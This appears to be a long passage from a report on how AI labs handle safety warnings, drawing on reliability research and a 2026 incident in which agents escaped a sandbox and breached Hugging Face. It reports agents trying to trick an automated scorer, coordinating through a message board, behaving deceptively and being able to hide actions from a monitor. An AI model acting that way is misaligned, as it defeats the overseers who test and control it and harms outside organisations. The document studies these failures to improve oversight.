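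| When something fails | They look for a scapegoat | They ask who broke the rules | They ask what caused it |
| When someone has a new idea | They suppress it | They see it as a problem | They try it out |

One company can fit all three of Westrum's types. OpenAI's frank account of the sycophancy episode looks generative, while its official programme for reporting flaws looked bureaucratic when a serious report stalled there. If the three dismissed safety researchers are right about why they lost their jobs, their dismissal was pathological. The types are therefore more useful for describing a team or an episode than for grading a whole lab.

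### Why the evidence for high reliability is weak

The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that had already succeeded, and Roberts acknowledges that most work in the field still selects cases by outcome. If 1,000 plants each had a 1% chance of disaster every year, about 740 would have clean records after 30 years through luck alone. Researchers who visited only those plants would find plenty of diligent staff and good habits, but could not tell whether the other 260 had been any different. Disaster research has the opposite weakness, because it studies only organisations that failed.

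The definition of high reliability was also loose. Roberts once proposed that an organisation was highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation would qualify. If a catastrophe is possible every second, an organisation that has one catastrophe a day still avoids catastrophe more than 86,000 times a day. They prefer to compare accident rates, by which landing on an aircraft carrier is fairly dangerous.

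Even if the practices caused the good records, they may not transfer to AI labs. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Nobody at an AI lab could claim this about a new model. Dulac and colleagues think the space shuttle is a better guide to technology at the edge of what engineers understand. At any one time it had more than 3,000 waivers, which allowed it to fly with potential problems unresolved.

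Reliability also took a long time to develop. American air traffic control grew out of a 1926 law, and in the 1930s controllers were still tracking planes with maps, blackboards and small boat-shaped weights. Roberts writes that all the organisations she studied took many years to reach the standard she saw. An AI lab, by contrast, is usually training its next generation of models by the time it has learned how the current one behaves.

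The researchers also observed the Navy in peacetime, when it had little reason to compromise on safety. A carrier's peacetime flights are mostly training, and a captain can cancel them in bad weather without serious consequences. In a war, speed matters too, and Dulac and colleagues suspect that safety suffers, although they could find no statistics comparing wartime with peacetime. AI labs are usually under pressure to move quickly, as a carrier is in wartime.

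The high-reliability cases do not refute Perrow, because they are loosely coupled systems, which he would expect to be safe. Roberts's colleague Weick disliked how "HRO" (high-reliability organisation) had become a catchword, because an organisation that believes it has earned the label may stop looking for problems.

### Sagan's test of both theories

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives, although the armed forces had discipline, money and every reason to prevent an accidental war. No such war had happened, which had made the high-reliability researchers seem right.

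One false alarm occurred on the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also alerted other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

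The military had installed the alarm as a safeguard, and its connection to other bases spread the mistake. This fits the first two limits that Sagan lists in a conference paper, *Limits of safety*: extra safeguards create hidden ways for several things to fail together, and tight coupling lets one failure quickly cause others. The third limit is that people learn too little from accidents and near misses because they have their own interests to protect. Officers whose careers depend on a clean record, for example, have little reason to publicise a close call.

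Sagan judged that the military had done its job "with less success than we knew" but better than anyone should reasonably have expected, in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Politicians had asked for weapons that would always work when ordered and never go off otherwise, and these demands conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a former launch officer, Bruce Blair, who said that until 1977 the Air Force had set the codes for unlocking its long-range missiles to "00000000", which avoided delaying a launch but did little to prevent an unauthorised one.

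Leveson and colleagues point out that Perrow's supporters can cite the near misses as evidence of how close the country came to disaster, while his opponents can cite them as evidence that the defences held. Counting near misses will not settle this, but it helps to ask how many defences remained when someone stopped the trouble. The system had a good margin if two more reliable checks stood between the pilots and a launch, but it was mostly luck if everything depended on one officer thinking to drive onto a runway. A lab can ask the same question after an incident with an AI agent.

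Sagan later applied his doubts about safeguards to guards at nuclear plants. He hypothesised that one fault could defeat several guards at once, that each guard may count on the others being alert, and that people at a plant may take more risks when they feel well protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a site as it added guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replies that such arguments are only a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, and that extra guards might still be a substantial benefit. Sagan accepts this. The lesson for a lab is to check that a new safeguard would not fail for the same reasons as the old ones.

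### Would well-organised labs still race?

Even if a lab fixed every fault described so far, so that warnings reached its leaders quickly and intact and the leaders understood them, they might still release a dangerous model because a competitor was about to release one. Competition may also cause many of the faults. A lab in a hurry has less time for tests, promotes managers who ship products and has little patience for staff who slow things down. If so, a reorganisation would leave the underlying cause in place. And if one lab became more careful and fell behind, investors and customers could move to a less careful one.

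Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe organisations that let business pressure override their safety procedures. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, the risk department ran a stress test and found that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and customers withdrew their money so fast that it collapsed.

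An invented example can separate the effects of better information and better incentives. Out of 100 models, 90 are harmless, 8 have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and 2 have a 5% chance. Competition leads the lab to release any model with a risk below 2%, although the public would want a limit of 0.2%. A badly organised lab cannot tell the models apart and knows only their average risk of 0.18%.

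| | Limit of 2% | Limit of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Lab cannot tell the models apart | 0.18 disasters expected | 0.18 |
| Lab knows each model's risk | 0.08 | 0 |

With better information alone, the lab stops the two worst models and prevents more than half of the expected harm. The stricter limit alone changes nothing, because the average model still passes. If the average risk were slightly higher, the stricter limit would stop all 100 models, including the 90 harmless ones. Even if competition is a large part of the problem, labs would still need good organisation after someone fixed the incentives.

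### The dispute over Chernobyl

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that disasters happen even without competition. The space race had largely ended by the time Challenger launched in 1986. The Chernobyl nuclear plant, which exploded the same year, was a state project with no commercial rivals. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax that killed at least 66 people, and investigators blamed a procedural failure and poor maintenance.

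According to Kroll and colleagues, the Soviet leadership wanted nuclear plants built quickly, and the industry overlooked hazards and design flaws in its haste. Before the Chernobyl accident, managers delayed a safety test for many hours so that the reactor could keep supplying factories trying to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift then ran the test that night without recognising the danger the delay had created. According to Dulac and colleagues, NASA was also under pressure in 1986 because it had to fly more missions to justify its budget.

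Both readings can be right. Chernobyl had no competitors, but it had quotas and deadlines. If governments ended the race between AI labs by merging them into one national project, its managers would probably still have a schedule to keep and superiors to impress.

### What would tell the explanations apart

If competition is the main cause, labs with the same rivals should fail at similar rates however they are organised, and a lab should cut more corners just after a rival's launch. If organisation matters more, failure rates should differ considerably between labs under the same pressure, and a lab that improves its reporting should have fewer failures even if its rivals stay the same. Perrow would expect even the best-run labs to keep having serious surprises, mostly from interactions that nobody had warned about.

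The Hugging Face incident partly supports several explanations. Telling OpenAI's security leaders about the message board would have taken minutes, so competition does not easily explain why nobody did. But executives had responded to a warning about poor monitoring by citing the launch schedule, as the competition theory predicts. The agents also exploited a previously unknown flaw, as Perrow would have expected. A single incident cannot show which explanation matters most across the industry.

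### Arnold's argument about cautious plans

In 2023 Raymond Arnold, who writes about AI safety, applied the high-reliability research to a plan that several labs favoured. The plan is to use today's AI to help make a slightly stronger AI safe, then use that one to help with the next, checking before each step whether it is safe to continue. Arnold assumed for the sake of argument that the technical part works, and asked what kind of organisation could carry out the plan.

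An indefinite pause has to be a real possibility at every step. Everyone with influence, including the engineers who do the hardest technical work, has to see being ready to stop as part of their job. Arnold thought this was unlikely to happen by itself. Care is slow and annoying, so staff who doubt the danger will find ways around the rules. Signs of danger may be subtle, and people are bad at noticing what they would rather not see. A manager who stops a project has to find other work for the staff, and staff who fear for their jobs will press for a restart. Researchers who disagree with a pause can also take their knowledge to a less careful company, which would move the danger elsewhere.

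Lab staff he spoke to agreed that these problems were hard, but he thought they felt too little urgency. He thought lab leaders had to make organisation one of their top three priorities, although he admitted he could not prove this.

Arnold's main example of how long the change might take was Genesis Health System, which ran five hospitals in Iowa and reported a large fall in serious safety events after an eight-year programme of management and cultural reform. Hospitals have advantages that labs lack, since a doctor usually finds out when a patient has come to harm, and nobody wants to kill patients. If hospitals needed eight years, a lab that started when Arnold wrote would finish in 2031, so he reasoned that labs expecting to build very powerful AI before then had to begin at once.

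The hospital evidence is weak because it comes from the organisation's own report, and Arnold said he did not know what its measure of safety events meant. He later suggested treating the eight years as a rough lower bound, even if the graph was exaggerated. One case cannot establish a lower bound, because other hospitals may have improved faster, and those that failed to improve are less likely to publish a graph. A lab might also change faster than a hospital chain because it is younger, or slower because it keeps hiring people who never learned the old habits. Arnold's argument about pauses does not depend on the eight-year figure.

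### Culture is not something to install

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend many of the same habits as the high-reliability researchers. They want labs to study near misses, encourage staff to question assumptions, and think about how an attacker might make a system fail. They call these practices "not a panacea", because AI will fail in new ways. They also accept Perrow's point that some accidents will happen, so they want labs to focus on keeping small accidents from growing into catastrophes. This is a sensible combination of the two theories, since staff can watch for trouble while engineers loosen the coupling.

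Kroll and colleagues think AI is less exceptional than this. They list six lessons that technology companies have failed to learn from older disasters. Companies misjudge risks, reward the wrong behaviour, work in a permanent rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators and users. They are right that none of this is new, but AI agents, unlike O-rings, sometimes try to get around safeguards, so labs probably need some new lessons as well as the old ones.

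A company can buy safety courses and appoint official critics without changing what happens when a critic objects. Yet the sociologist Susan Silbey noticed that engineers often talk about safety culture as if it were an operating system that a company could install. Experiments have found that an appointed devil's advocate has limited effect if colleagues see the role as a formality. OpenAI's plan to have a team member write a dissent for each training run could fail in this way, although requiring the training team to respond makes the dissent a little harder to ignore.

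In aviation, a good culture allows a junior pilot to overrule a senior one. According to Kroll and colleagues, whether this works depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster. If it has to debate this again each time, it will often put the deadline first.

Large technology companies already make a commitment of this kind to keep their websites running. Their reliability engineers agree an "error budget" with management in advance. If a service must be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that time, new features have to wait. Leaders can often overrule the delay, but they must explain why afterwards in a written review.

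The arrangement works partly because the company itself loses customers when its service fails. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people, so a lab's leaders have more reason to overrule a safety budget when a competitor is close behind. Kroll and colleagues conclude that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, someone outside the company must enforce the commitment.

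## How lab decisions can be studied

Outsiders who want to hold a lab to its commitments first have to find out how it makes decisions. The evidence comes from published policies, incident investigations, court cases, journalism, staff surveys and, since 2026, outside evaluators who work inside the labs. For nearly all of this evidence, somebody chose what to disclose.

### Published policies

Safety frameworks are the easiest evidence to get. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible for doing so. For each of the 780 scores, the paper gives the passages behind it and the reasoning.

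Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and these combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and it was often unclear who had the final say or could veto a decision.

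The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. It comes from the risk management framework by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, both of whom also worked on the evaluation. Someone with different views on good risk management might score the same documents differently. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so its 34% score applies to an older version.

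A policy is weak evidence of practice, because a lab may run careful reviews that it has never described, or publish rules that its staff ignore. The problem is worse for risk culture, which the researchers also scored, because a document cannot show how managers react to bad news.

Policies are most useful for studying lab decisions when they are precise enough to compare with records. Anthropic had a three-month deadline for tests, so it could tell that one round had finished three days late. Most of the twelve companies used wording like a promise to pause development "as appropriate", which is too vague for anyone to find a similar lapse.

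### The METR and Redwood report

An investigation after an incident can go much deeper. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It gave the two organisations about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and arranged conversations with staff. METR and Redwood's 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

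Using this access, METR and Redwood found that the agents behind the attack could already produce the answers to the test, and were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting them. This finding, which no policy document or press release could have revealed, corrected a common account by journalists, who had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

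The investigation was small for the amount of material. Three researchers had two days at OpenAI, and the company later invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". In one case, an AI agent's summary of a transcript did not make clear that the agent in the transcript had acted deceptively. The researchers also could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down.

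The most serious restriction for studying decisions was that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. That left out the earlier missed signals, from the message board that one of OpenAI's teams saw in May to the compromised server that responders found on 5 July. METR and Redwood could therefore explain how the agents cooperated, but not why people who had seen them cooperating let the work continue. The only official account of those decisions is OpenAI's own, which gives dates and outcomes but very little about what the staff were thinking.

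An investigation of a lab's decisions should cover events from the time somebody first noticed something wrong. If it covers only the attack that followed and its aftermath, it leaves out the period when a different decision could have prevented the harm.

### Court records, journalism and staff surveys

Courts can force people to answer questions and hand over documents. Without Musk's case against OpenAI, the public would know much less about Sutskever's memo or what Murati thought of the board. Witnesses testify under oath, and lawyers for the other side can challenge them. But lawyers ask only about what is relevant to their claims, so they had good reason to ask about the dismissal of a chief executive but not about how OpenAI handles routine alerts.

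A newer case that is closer to that subject is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026. The state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also accused the company of having a culture that puts growth above safety. These are allegations, and the count of 80 depends on what the state treats as an incident. If the case goes ahead, the state may obtain internal messages that show who knew what, though a settlement could keep them private.

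Journalists can publish much sooner than a court, and they can protect people who would otherwise stay silent. But staff who think a decision went badly have more reason to call a reporter than staff who think it went well, and editors prefer stories about missed warnings to stories about warnings that managers handled promptly. Some outlets are also in dispute with the lab. The New York Times and the parent company of Mother Jones, for example, have both sued OpenAI. These biases don't make the stories false, and a leaked e-mail is good evidence that somebody gave a warning. But even a hundred such stories would not show what share of warnings a lab ignores.

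A survey could in principle measure that share, because it also reaches people who would never contact a reporter, but those who kept quiet may be less likely to reply. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees have kept quiet about a safety worry. If 30% of them reply and 60% of everyone else does, 60 of the 540 replies come from people who kept quiet, giving an estimate of 11% when the true figure is 20%. The surveyors could check for this by picking 50 non-respondents at random, persuading as many as possible to answer, and comparing their answers with the original replies. They would also need to contact people who have resigned.

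### Embedded assessors

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee. METR and Redwood tried a limited version of this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, separately from their report on the incident. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site.

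METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from it. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither group has verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which only a broad summary is public.

In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three planned tiers. In the lowest, evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. On those terms, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological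 weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

On 16 November OpenAI announced four assessors of its own in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
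- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

The agreements differ a good deal. Apollo and Transluce describe theirs in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. The table compares both with METR's agreement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
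|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert oversight | The quality and coverage of alignment tests |
| Time | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks |
| Talks with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Mainly with people OpenAI has approved | With people OpenAI has approved |
| What the lab can remove | Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
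| What the assessor can publish | Its findings, without prior approval | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

In September Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access". Transluce says it does not have this. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, replied to critics that the company was giving "deep access" to the tools and models most important for checking safety claims.

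### Rules on talking, disputes and publication

The rules on conversations matter most for finding lost warnings. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer whose manager had dismissed her warning might well decide not to talk to an assessor if the company had to know about it. None of the assessors can read the company's Slack channels, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

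Anthropic wants its staff to treat METR's team like colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Transluce has the clearest procedure for disputes. A disagreement about access or redactions goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also go to the committee directly, and will give it the unredacted report. This gives board members a source of information that the executives cannot edit, which OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023.

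Labs have a legitimate reason to redact, since the facts that make a risk serious may also be trade secrets. But readers may take missing information to mean that assessors found no problem. Several agreements reduce this danger by letting assessors describe what is missing. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they cover. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. According to Zvi, if OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. In their summer pilot, however, METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose redactions.

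The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. An internal prototype drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found the same behaviour in a similar model, it could report it to the board committee but not to the public.

### Conflicts of interest

Assessors need a lab's permission to do their work, and they usually want to be invited back. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) forbids payment that depends on the result and excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company from the evaluation. Apollo still normally charges the companies it evaluates, because it thinks evaluators should earn a fair market rate. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing power.

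Transluce will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard leaves large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could negotiate a well-paid job at the lab while writing the report. He also argues that the standard cannot deal with future access, which a lab can use to influence a current evaluation without paying anyone.

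Refusing payment does not solve this second problem. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a larger assessment, but OpenAI will decide whether it can. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that Zvi relays. Goodfire's refusal suggests some independence, but a lab should not be considering whether to buy its evaluators. A lab would have less influence if somebody else chose the assessors, or if it had to agree to several visits before the first one began.

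### Models or decisions

An assessor can find that a model is deceptive without learning whether anyone at the lab already knew, whom they told, or what happened next. To learn those things, the assessor has to examine people's decisions.

METR can study how decisions are made at Anthropic. Its remit includes the company's safety practices and risk management, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. However, METR cannot see legally privileged information, and lawyers tend to be present when a company makes its most difficult decisions, so METR may not be able to see part of the record of those decisions.

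The four assessors at OpenAI mainly study models, tests and monitoring. Zvi points out that none of them is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's planned follow-up would come closer, because OpenAI intends to include information on how test results inform its release decisions.

METR has also tried a way of assessing companies that doesn't require placing someone inside them for months. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. This suits the study of organisations better than reviewing a single model does, because reporting lines and habits outlast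 any one model. But the companies supplied the information about themselves and approved which non-public parts METR could disclose.

### Leveson's method

Even with enough access, investigators need a way to turn interviews and logs into an explanation. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and one of Perrow's critics, treats an accident as a failure of control. In her account, safety depends on constraints, such as "agents under test must not reach the internet", and on the people and machines that enforce them. If a constraint isn't enforced, an accident can happen even when every part works as its designers intended.

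Each controller, whether it is an engineer, a committee or a monitoring program, needs a goal, a way to act, feedback about what is happening, and a reasonably accurate picture of the system. Leveson's procedure for investigating accidents, CAST, has five parts:

1. Define the system, the loss, the hazard that led to it and the constraints that should have prevented it.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who gives instructions to whom and what feedback they receive.
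3. For each controller, establish what they were responsible for, what they did, and why it made sense to them at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or a gradual loosening of safeguards.
5. Recommend changes, and follow up on whether they work.

Applied to the Hugging Face incident, the third part would begin like this:

| Controller | Decision | What they believed | What they did not know |
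|---|---|---|---|
| On-call staff, 27 June | The run could continue | The activity came from a hacking test | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the server the day before |
| Incident response leaders, 5 to 7 July | Tests could resume | Agents had exploited flaws in the server, and staff had closed the ones they found | The agents were using a message board |
| Safety and Security Committee | Not public | Not public | Not public |

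The problems in each row need different fixes. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known on 27 June that the agents had taken control of the server, so the on-call staff needed better monitoring. The leaders needed to be told something their staff already knew. An investigator would then ask what the on-call instructions said about agents communicating, who would have had to approve a stop, and whether the people on duty expected to get into trouble for delaying a test. An assessor can also use the empty cells to decide whom to interview next.

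CAST's recommendations depend on where investigators set the boundaries of the system, and would be different if they included competitors or regulators. Each analysis explains a single accident, so it cannot show whether a weakness usually leads to harm. Investigators also know the outcome, so hindsight can affect how they judge earlier decisions.

### Hindsight bias

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed how much knowing the outcome of an event distorts people's judgement of how likely it was. He gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, listed four possible outcomes, and asked how likely each had been given the facts in the account. People who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a chance of about 34%. Those whose account included an extra sentence saying that the British had won gave it about 57%.

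When Fischhoff told other groups that a different outcome had occurred, they judged that outcome more likely. In further experiments, he asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, or to answer as others who didn't know it had. They still overestimated how predictable it had been. Asking an investigator to ignore the outcome is therefore not enough to prevent this error.

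A lab could have reviewers judge warnings without knowing what followed. A non-reviewer would prepare a file on each warning, containing only what staff knew on the day, and mix the files from before an incident with files from quiet weeks. Reviewers would then say what they would have done. The view that somebody should have reported the May message board seems fairly safe, but everyone who holds it knows what happened in July. That view would be much better supported if most reviewers picked out that file from 30 others.

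Studying those quiet weeks also reveals the warnings that came to nothing, which investigators miss because they usually work backwards from an incident. Suppose a lab has 20,000 test runs in a year, with 400 network alerts and 10 incidents. An alert came before 8 of the incidents, but 98% of the alerts led to nothing, so an employee who let one pass was usually right. An investigator who looked only at the 10 incidents could conclude that only a careless lab would ignore the alerts.

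The full count also shows that the alerts are worth checking, which the 10 incidents alone could not show. Runs with an alert end in an incident 2% of the time (8 in 400), about 200 times as often as runs without one (2 in 19,600, or about 0.01%). If each check takes two hours, the lab spends 800 hours to find 8 incidents in advance, or 100 hours per incident.

### A study that a lab could run

A study could address these problems by following warnings from the day they arise. It would need one willing lab, a few researchers with access to its records, and perhaps a year.

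The researchers would log each warning when somebody first records it, in an alert, a chat message, a test report or an anonymous channel. They would rate its seriousness that day, before anyone knows the outcome. If there are too many warnings to follow, they could take a random sample. They would then trace who received each warning, what each person passed on, and who made the final decision. Since a permanent record can make people less candid, the researchers should store names separately and never give them to managers.

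The simplest thing to measure is the delay between the first observation and the decision. In the Hugging Face incident, this was 55 days. A team at OpenAI saw the message board and the disallowed internet access on 26 May, and the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack.

The total delay is more useful when broken into stages. The alert of 27 June came 32 days after the first observation, the discovery of the compromised server on 5 July came 8 days after that, and another 15 days passed until 20 July. More than half of the delay came before the on-call staff were involved, so a researcher would start by asking whom the May team told.

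The measured delay also depends on which event counts as the decision. It was 32 days if the decision was the on-call staff's advice on 27 June, and 40 days if it was taking the server offline on 5 July. Researchers should choose the event before they collect any data, or they could make almost any lab look fast or slow.

A lab's average decision time will be misleadingly low if it leaves out warnings that haven't been decided. Suppose a lab logs ten warnings and decides seven of them after 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 days, while the other three are still open after 60. The average for the seven is about 5 days, but the average for all ten is at least 21 days and still rising. The median for all ten is 6.5 days, however long the open warnings take, but the lab should publish it together with the number still open.

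Records of genuine warnings leave out the ones nobody noticed. The lab can address this by planting test reports, much as many companies send their staff fake phishing emails. Researchers could plant a line in a training log to see whether anyone notices it, or file a report with a team leader to see whether it reaches somebody who can stop the work. They could also give half of the evidence to one team and half to another, and see whether anybody puts the two together.

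Staff should know that tests with planted safety reports happen, but not when, and the lab should promise not to punish anyone who misses one. A few senior people need to know which reports are fake so that they can step in before somebody halts an expensive run. Planted reports may also be clearer than real ones, which would make the lab look better at handling reports than it is. Researchers could reduce this problem by copying old warnings whose importance was hard to judge at the time.

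Small numbers limit what the tests can show. If 12 of 20 planted reports reach a decision-maker, the lab's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. That is too imprecise for ranking labs, but enough to correct a chief executive who believes that everything important reaches her. If most of the 8 lost reports stopped with the same team, the lab would also know to look at that team.

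The results would be easier to publish than most of what assessors find, because the number of warnings, the share that arrived and the delay at each step do not reveal how a model works. A lab could not easily claim them as trade secrets. METR's remit at Anthropic already seems wide enough to include such a study, although Anthropic would have to cooperate for reports to be planted. OpenAI would first have to allow one of its assessors to study its decisions.

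## Escalation rules and the power to stop work

A lab that knows where its warnings get lost can fix those points one at a time. Most fixes that labs and older industries have tried in day-to-day work address only one or two of the six steps, so a lab needs several.

| Step | How it fails | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Nobody is watching | Monitoring of every run |
| Recognising | People explain an oddity away | Written triggers, premortems |
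| Reporting | Staff fear blame or don't know whom to tell | Round-the-clock paging, limited immunity |
| Combining | Each team has one piece of the evidence | Response teams drawn from several departments |
| Deciding | Nobody knows who may stop the work, or the person who wants to stop has to prove the danger | Settled decision rights, pausing by default |
| Carrying out | The order does not reach the machines | A central stop system |

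### OpenAI's escalation protocol

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in sets out a protocol that covers most of these steps. The protocol starts with triggers ranked by severity. Staff must escalate behaviours such as an agent trying to get past a boundary, agents coordinating across runs without permission, and agents getting around another organisation's security controls. An engineer who sees one of these no longer has to decide whether it looks dangerous. Such a rule would have required the team that saw agents using a message board in May to report it.

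Automated monitors check the agents' reasoning and tool use. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. The company expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It was also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

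The protocol is also meant to name the teams that must join each response and settle who has the authority to pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders, and approve a restart. In August, OpenAI was still developing the triggers and had only promised to name the owners and settle who had that authority. Responders therefore knew they were expected to pause, but might not have known whether a research director could overrule them.

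The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas before the Challenger launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to stop.

The 30-minute rule might still have failed on 27 June, when on-call staff let a suspicious run continue. They could have classed the alert as a false positive because it came from a hacking test, or as real because they had also found the message board. A written trigger for unauthorised coordination would have removed that ambiguity. The rule therefore depends on the triggers, which were less finished.

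### What the replay can prove

On 29 October OpenAI published a test of its new monitors. It had run them on a replay of the recorded activity from July, Business Today reported. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes such an alert would have given responders "time to interrupt the activity", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

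The result depends on which escape OpenAI counted from. According to its August chronology, agents reached the public internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before secrets were first taken from a Hugging Face server. An alert half an hour after that escape would have come three days before the breach, so the 30-hour figure probably refers to a later escape, on 9 July. If so, it would be useful to know whether the monitors also flagged the first one.

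A replay is a good way to find a useless monitor. If the system had missed the July activity even when its designers knew what to look for, OpenAI would have had to start again. Passing is weaker evidence, because a poor monitor can also pass if its designers have adjusted it to fit the July records. Suppose such a monitor passes 80% of the time and a good one passes 95% of the time. A pass would then raise an initial 50% chance that the monitor is good to only 54%. If the designers had never seen the records, a poor monitor might pass only 20% of the time, and a pass would raise the chance to 83%.

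The replay shows that switching on OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour was a real repair, since OpenAI acknowledges that they were not active in the July evaluations. But no outsider has published a check of the replay, and a recording cannot test how people respond to alerts. OpenAI had alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the work went on or soon resumed.

A real escape in September also tested how people responded. A model in training exploited a mistake in the network's settings to reach the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. This is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew in advance that the escape would happen. But it is only one case, and a monitor that misses half of all escapes would still have an even chance of catching any one of them. OpenAI also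 could not report escapes that nobody noticed.

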